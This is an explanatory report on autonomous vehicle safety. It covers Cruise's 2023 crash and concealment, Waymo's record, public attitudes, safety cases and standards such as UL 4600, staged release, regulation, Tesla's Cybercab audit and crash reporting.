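On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Two days later, the company stopped driverless operations nationwide. It then recalled 950 cars, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024, General Motors said it would stop funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion.

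### The injury and the concealment

Some of these consequences have a clear cause. The dragging led to the recall, because Cruise would have had to change how its cars responded to a collision even if it had been fully honest. The incomplete reporting led to the federal penalties. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for leaving the dragging out of crash reports, and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report.

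The loss of the permits is harder to explain, because the DMV said both that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV knew from the start that a Cruise car had hit the woman, and it let the company continue. It then learned about the dragging, and that Cruise had left it out, at about the same time, so we can't tell from the dates which mattered more.

After a Cruise vehicle collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the DMV made the company halve its fleet but left its permits in place. Cruise hadn't hidden that failure, which suggests that concealment made the DMV's response to the October injury harsher, but that injury was also much worse.

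Even an honest company would probably have had to stop operating for a while, since every car with the same software could have dragged someone. Concealment made it harder to resume, because a regulator that can't trust a company's account of a crash has little reason to believe its claim that the problem is fixed.

When General Motors closed the business, it cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. By then Cruise had put some cars back on the road with human supervisors, so the crash did not force the closure by itself. But the crash did stop Cruise's driverless service for more than a year while Waymo was expanding.

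### Why Waymo kept running

Waymo has also had widely publicised failures. Its cars passed stopped school buses, blocked emergency crews during the San Francisco power cut and hit a child in Santa Monica, yet its driverless service continued and grew. California barred it from freeways in November 2026 but left the rest of its service in place.

Severity is one likely reason, since none of these failures is known to have injured anyone as badly as the Cruise crash did. Waymo could also point to a long safety record, and it told NHTSA about the Santa Monica crash the same day. But it was initially secretive about the cars that stalled in the power cut.

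The contrast fits the idea that concealing a serious injury does more damage than a series of failures that become public. But two companies are too few to test this, especially since they also differ in their safety records and in how long their owners were willing to lose money.

A good crash record doesn't settle every objection. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, accepts that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but argues that road users also need a plain-language "safety contract" explaining what the robotaxis will do around emergency crews, school buses and roadworks.

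### Is the public being unreasonable?

Shariff and colleagues argue that biases against self-driving cars could cost many lives. They cite a 2017 RAND report, which estimated that introducing such cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Waymo's figures give this argument some real-world support, because they imply that its cars had about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

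There is good evidence that people sometimes choose the more dangerous option. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff (2003) in which participants compared a vaccine that had a 2% chance of not working with one that had a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. The second was safer overall, but participants preferred the first, apparently because they could not accept that something meant to protect them might hurt them. A company that advertises its cars as life-savers may provoke the same reaction when one of them injures somebody.

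The opposing view is that people judge more than the number of injuries. The woman in San Francisco had not agreed to take part in Cruise's service and gained nothing from it. In the University of Texas survey, three in four Americans thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport. Accountability also matters. After a humanoid robot kicked a boy in Xinjiang, his mother complained about how slowly the staff reacted.

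A strong reaction to a single failure can also be rational. If a robotaxi does something terrible, every car with the same software may do it too, whereas we learn little about other human drivers from what one of them does. Chu and colleagues add that harsh judgements may reflect reasonable doubts about a new technology, or useful pressure to improve it.

These arguments don't justify all the public reactions found in the surveys and experiments. In Chu's story, another vehicle's sudden lane change set off the crash, and participants still blamed the machine more than they blamed a human driver in the same position. The argument about who bears the risk is also weaker for Waymo, because its cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. It is stronger for a new company with no safety record, and for harms that crash rates don't include, such as a delayed ambulance.

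The two sides disagree most about people who still prefer a human driver after hearing that a machine is just as safe. Shariff and colleagues call this an aversion to algorithms. When Liu, Wang and Vincent presented the two kinds of vehicle as equally safe, participants accepted less risk from the self-driving one because they trusted it less, although negative feelings also contributed to some of their reluctance. Some people may doubt the safety figure they are given, and Cruise's incomplete account of its crash gives them some reason to doubt figures from companies.

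Many of the public's demands would barely delay a safe service. In the poll of three Texas cities that FOX 4 reported, 80% to 83% of respondents wanted companies to report every collision to the government, and 72% to 79% wanted mandatory fines when the technology malfunctions. A vehicle safety advocacy group ran the poll, so its questions may have encouraged those answers. Still, mandatory reporting would be a small burden for a careful operator, whereas banning a service with Waymo's record would probably lead to more injuries.

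## How release decisions combine the evidence

Before a company puts a robot or driverless car among the public, someone has to decide whether the track results, simulations, test miles and design analyses are enough evidence that it is safe. Testers say they have no generally effective way to make that judgement. Engineers usually set out the evidence in a safety case so that other people can see what they are relying on, but they still have to make the decision themselves.

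### A safety case for a delivery robot

A claim in a safety case is a statement about the system that could be true or false. Evidence is a record of what people have measured or observed, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers divide a large claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support directly.

Suppose a company wants to run 60-kilogram delivery robots on one town's pavements, in daylight, at up to 1.5 metres a second. Its main claim is that the robots don't expose anyone there to unreasonable risk. A short, invented safety case might look like this:

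| Claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| The robot detects people in time | 4,000 staged encounters with adults, children and wheelchair users | The encounters resemble those on the town's pavements |
| It stops before touching them | Braking tests on dry, wet and sloping ground | It can always stop within the distance at which it detects people |
| Any contact is unlikely to cause serious injury | Crash tests with adult and child dummies | The robot is slow and has a soft cover |
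| It is safe once it has stopped | 2,000 hours of public trials without a complaint | A stationary robot can't run into anyone |

The claim about stopped robots is the weakest. A robot 60 centimetres wide that stops in the middle of a 1.8-metre pavement leaves 60 centimetres on each side, which is too narrow for most wheelchairs. A wheelchair user then has to wait or go into the road. A robot that stops on a dropped kerb could also trap them in the road as the traffic lights change. Better detection wouldn't help, because the robot has already detected the person and stopped as designed.

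The trial hours are also weaker evidence than they seem. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend asking how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure they describe is

(*P*(*e*|*c*) − *P*(*e*|¬*c*)) / (*P*(*e*|*c*) + *P*(*e*|¬*c*)),

where *P*(*e*|*c*) is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and *P*(*e*|¬*c*) is its probability if the claim is false. A score near zero means that the evidence says little either way.

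Suppose the chance of receiving no complaints is 95% if stopped robots are safe and still 80% if they aren't, because people who squeeze past a robot rarely report it. The score is only 0.09. If the robots instead measured the free space at every stop, an unsafe robot might have only a 5% chance of producing a log that shows no problems, and the score would be 0.90. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on real cases, but even a rough answer of "low" or "high" would have revealed this problem.

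The company could require its robots to leave 90 centimetres free and never wait on a dropped kerb. That works except on rubbish collection days, when bins fill the edge of the pavement.

### Recording doubt

Engineers use the word "defeater" for a reason to doubt a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish evidence that is too weak to support a claim, such as the absence of complaints, from evidence that contradicts it, such as a video of a wheelchair user forced into the road. Safety case writers usually want the case to succeed, so they may not look hard for either problem. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want developers to document their search for defeaters, and suggest writing a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe.

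They also want each step of the argument to be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. The delivery robot's case would then also need to claim that the table covers every way the robot could hurt someone, which nobody can establish for a public pavement.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept some remaining doubts if developers know about them and have consciously decided what to do about them. But they don't consider a conclusion justified while unidentified doubts may remain. Applied strictly, this standard would rule out a safety case for almost any open environment. In practice, developers can search thoroughly for doubts before release and keep looking afterwards.

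They also need to record what they find. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) draws on 46 papers to list 16 things that a record of a doubt should include. For the bins, the company would note who raised the problem, which software version and streets it affects, how serious it is, what risk remains after any fix, and what should prompt another review. It would also keep the objections it rejected, with its reasons, so that an investigator could later check whether it had dismissed a warning. The researchers tried the format on two example systems, which shows that engineers can use it but not that it prevents accidents.

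### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 is an American safety standard for autonomous products, including driverless cars, mining and farm machines, and light drones. It lists the topics that a safety case must address, such as risk analysis, testing, data quality and the machine's interaction with people. But according to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard sets no acceptable level of risk, pass mark or requirements for ethical release decisions. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that whoever writes the safety case has to define what "safe" means. Two companies could therefore both follow the standard and release machines with very different levels of risk.

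The standard is more specific about what happens after release. It requires companies to use safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes these as measurements with a threshold, each linked to a claim in the safety case. The delivery company might track how often a stopped robot leaves less than 90 centimetres free, with a limit of one stop in 1,000. If the robots exceed the limit, the claim no longer holds and the company has to respond, for example by lowering their speed, keeping them off some streets or, in an extreme case, taking the fleet out of service.

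Besides counting past injuries, companies need indicators that give earlier warning, such as unexpected activations of a backup system. These indicators have limits, because a claim in the safety case can be false while its indicator looks normal, and a large safety case has too many claims to monitor all of them. Ratiu and colleagues suggest watching for accidents that no indicator predicted. If a robot injures someone while every measurement is within its limit, the company has been measuring the wrong things.

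In the third edition of its standard, UL added requirements for how a system should behave after an incident, the stage at which a Cruise robotaxi dragged the woman it had hit.

### How Waymo decides

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) explains how Waymo organises its safety case, whose main claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo groups hazards by whether they come from the design of the hardware and software, from how the car drives, or from running the service, including remote assistance. Critics have warned that safety cases tend to include only favourable evidence, and Waymo hoped to ease this concern by publishing its approach. But it didn't publish the safety case itself, so outsiders can't check whether the evidence is good enough.

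Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the 12 criteria that Waymo uses to review a release. Several concern problems that later became public:

- Predicted crash rates, compared with those of human drivers.
- How often cars stop in the wrong place, get stranded or delay other vehicles.
- How well cars obey traffic laws, including their success rate per encounter for the most important rules.
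- How well cars handle situations that could cause severe injuries, and how often engineers still discover new ones.
- Whether monitoring in the field reveals new risks, which can lead Waymo to suspend all or part of the service.

Specialists report on each criterion to a committee of senior staff, which makes a recommendation to Waymo's safety board. The board considers the results together because, according to Waymo, nobody can yet combine such different risks into a single number. No criterion automatically takes priority, although individual events have blocked releases.

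This flexibility is reasonable, since a low predicted crash rate shouldn't be enough to approve a car that passes stopped school buses. But it makes the decision hard to check. The paper gives no numerical targets, so if the board approves a release despite a weak result, outsiders can't tell whether it had a good reason or wanted to expand quickly. The software that began passing stopped school buses in 2025 presumably went through such a review, but the public doesn't know what success rate Waymo required or predicted.

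### Releasing in stages

Waymo's board also decides how to release new software. It can limit the driving conditions, introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's mileage and divide that mileage between cities. More generally, a staged release has five steps:

1. The company starts in narrow conditions, such as a few streets in dry weather.
2. People supervise the machines closely.
3. The company removes supervision or adds new conditions only if the machines meet criteria that it set in advance.
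4. It monitors whether they perform as well as it predicted.
5. It restricts or withdraws them if an important assumption turns out to be wrong.

A mileage cap limits the harm from a fault that nobody knows about. Suppose a software update causes one serious injury per two million miles. If the company stops to review the results after 200,000 miles, there is about a 10% chance that the fault will have seriously injured someone. If it gives the update to a fleet that drives two million miles a week, the chance is 63% in the first week.

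But there is also a 90% chance that the small release will end without a serious injury, and the company may wrongly conclude that the update is safe. It therefore has to look for milder signs of trouble, such as sudden braking or cars passing too close to people. Setting the criteria in advance also makes it harder to treat a month without a serious injury as proof of safety.

Withdrawing a service is only useful if the company fixes the problem before restoring it. Waymo resumed freeway driving in June 2026 but had to stop again in November.

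### The public's part in the test

Once autonomous vehicles leave the test track, pedestrians and other road users become part of the test. Someone who volunteers for a drug trial gives consent and can leave, and an independent committee can often stop the trial. A pedestrian beside a new robotaxi has none of these protections. The ethical objection, which applies even if few people get hurt, is that a company shouldn't expose people to a risk they didn't accept so that it can collect evidence for its own product.

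The usual reply is that human drivers will keep injuring people while everyone waits for more evidence. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles. A company's new car has a 90% chance of being good, with one crash per million miles, and a 10% chance of being bad, with 12. The expected number of injury crashes over the next 100 million miles depends on the decision:

| Decision | Expected injury crashes |
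|---|---|
| Keep the human drivers | 400 |
| Use the new car for all 100 million miles | 210 |
| Try it for one million miles, then continue only if it is good | 131 |

One million miles would almost certainly be enough to distinguish the two versions. If the car is bad, the trial would add about eight injury crashes, whereas a full release would add 800. Staged release is therefore much better than either alternative, if we ignore the time the trial takes.

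The calculation is also too permissive. By the same reasoning, a company with only a 3% chance of having a good car could justify the trial, because the possible benefits are so large and the trial is so small. Few people would accept that, especially if they lived where the company held the trial. Any public release needs to meet a minimum standard of evidence, as well as show a favourable balance of expected injuries.

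The example also assumes that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile driven by a person. An empty test car doesn't replace a human-driven trip, so it adds risk without an immediate benefit. A million miles would also provide almost no evidence about the rate of deaths. RAND's estimate of how many lives could be lost by waiting assumes that the cars are already safer than human drivers, which a new company has yet to show.

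The ethical objection is therefore strongest when a company has little evidence, and weakens as the evidence improves. A company can also reduce it by supervising early trials closely, publishing the conditions under which it will stop, and compensating, without a long dispute, anyone it injures.

### Who gives permission

Governments differ on who has to be convinced before release.

| Place | Who decides before release | Main requirement |
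|---|---|---|
| United States, federal rules | The manufacturer | The vehicle meets federal safety standards |
| California | State agencies | The company qualifies for permits to operate in stated conditions |
| Great Britain, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government | The vehicle is as safe as a careful and competent human driver |
| European Union | A national approval authority | The vehicle and its maker meet EU rules for automated driving |

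American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA checks compliance afterwards. States can also require their own permits. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, for example, approved an expanded operational design domain for Waymo in November 2025.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but the full system can't operate until further regulations are made. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027 and to allow small pilot passenger services from spring 2026. The Act makes a company responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives, and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame.

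A safety standard based on careful and competent drivers is higher than one based on the average driver, but it is harder to check with crash statistics because nobody has a separate crash rate for careful and competent drivers. Regulators will also have to judge how a car behaves in particular situations, such as passing a school at drop-off time.

Under the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, the approval authority reviews the maker's safety evidence, audits the maker's safety management and arranges tests. As adopted, the regulation covered only small production runs, which for cars means up to 1,500 of each type a year. Its indicative target is one death per ten million hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 miles an hour. No maker could do that before approval, so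 the authority has to rely mainly on other evidence.

Approval before release lets outside reviewers look for weak assumptions before anyone gets hurt. But they still depend heavily on evidence from the maker, and reviewing every software update in detail could delay important fixes. Self-certification is faster, but any challenge from regulators comes after the machines are already in use.

### The Cybercab

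On 3 September 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in its Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened audit query AQ26002 the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will examine the process and data behind Tesla's certification, including how far it relied on Tesla's judgment that some federal standards don't apply to the car.

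A week later, NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath, with penalties of up to $139 million for failing to answer fully and truthfully (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). One issue is a standard that requires drivers to operate the main brakes with a foot control. Lambert expects Tesla to argue that rules for human drivers don't apply to a car that does all the driving itself. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had used temporary controls to certify the car, which could conflict with rules against disabling required safety equipment.

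Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that Tesla replied by the extended deadline of 30 October, but the public version of its reply contains only one sentence, which says the whole file is confidential.

Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, instead asked NHTSA to exempt its own car, which has no steering wheel, and in July 2026 received approval for a limited commercial service, according to Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. NHTSA is proposing to drop the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles that only drive themselves. But Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that the existing standards remain in force until the agency finishes its changes.

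The audit is about whether Tesla's car meets these standards, so the result won't show how well the software drives or whether the car is safe. Still, manual controls can be useful in a driverless car. During the San Francisco power cut, emergency workers moved some stalled Waymos themselves, which may be harder in a car without a steering wheel.

Congress could require more direct evidence about driving. The SELF DRIVE Act, which House members proposed in early 2026, would make companies prepare a safety case for their automated driving systems. The bill will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

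### Learning after release

A federal order, which NHTSA amended in June 2025, requires US companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. They have five days to report the more serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital, involve a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. They report less serious crashes monthly if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

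The damage threshold excludes many trivial scrapes, which makes the records easier to use. It may also exclude a light bump that would have revealed a serious fault in detecting obstacles. The order doesn't require companies to report near misses, traffic violations that harm nobody, or the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

Members of the public fill some of these gaps. In September 2026, someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate whether Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, and linked to three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports and no crashes. The agency agreed to evaluate the petition but has not established that the allegation is true.

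Aviation has a more systematic way to learn from near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system that removes the names of people who send in reports and publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations if they report them promptly.

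A similar system would probably help robotaxi companies learn from one another. A company whose cars entered a closed lane could describe how the cones were arranged, and others could test the same layout that week. The benefits across sectors are less certain, because hospital robot developers have little use for details of freeway cones. But a report could also identify the assumption that failed. "We assumed that a stopped machine is safe" is a useful warning for people who design robotaxis, pavement robots and hospital carts, even though they would need different tests.

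Copying the aviation system would also be difficult. Pilots usually know when they have narrowly avoided an accident, but a driverless car that nearly hits someone because it didn't detect them may fail to record the near miss for the same reason. Companies would need independent ways to find these events, such as checking recordings with different software or accepting reports from bystanders. Competitors might also withhold embarrassing details. The number of voluntary reports depends mostly on how willing people are to send them, so regulators would still need mandatory crash reports and mileage data to measure how often the cars cause harm.
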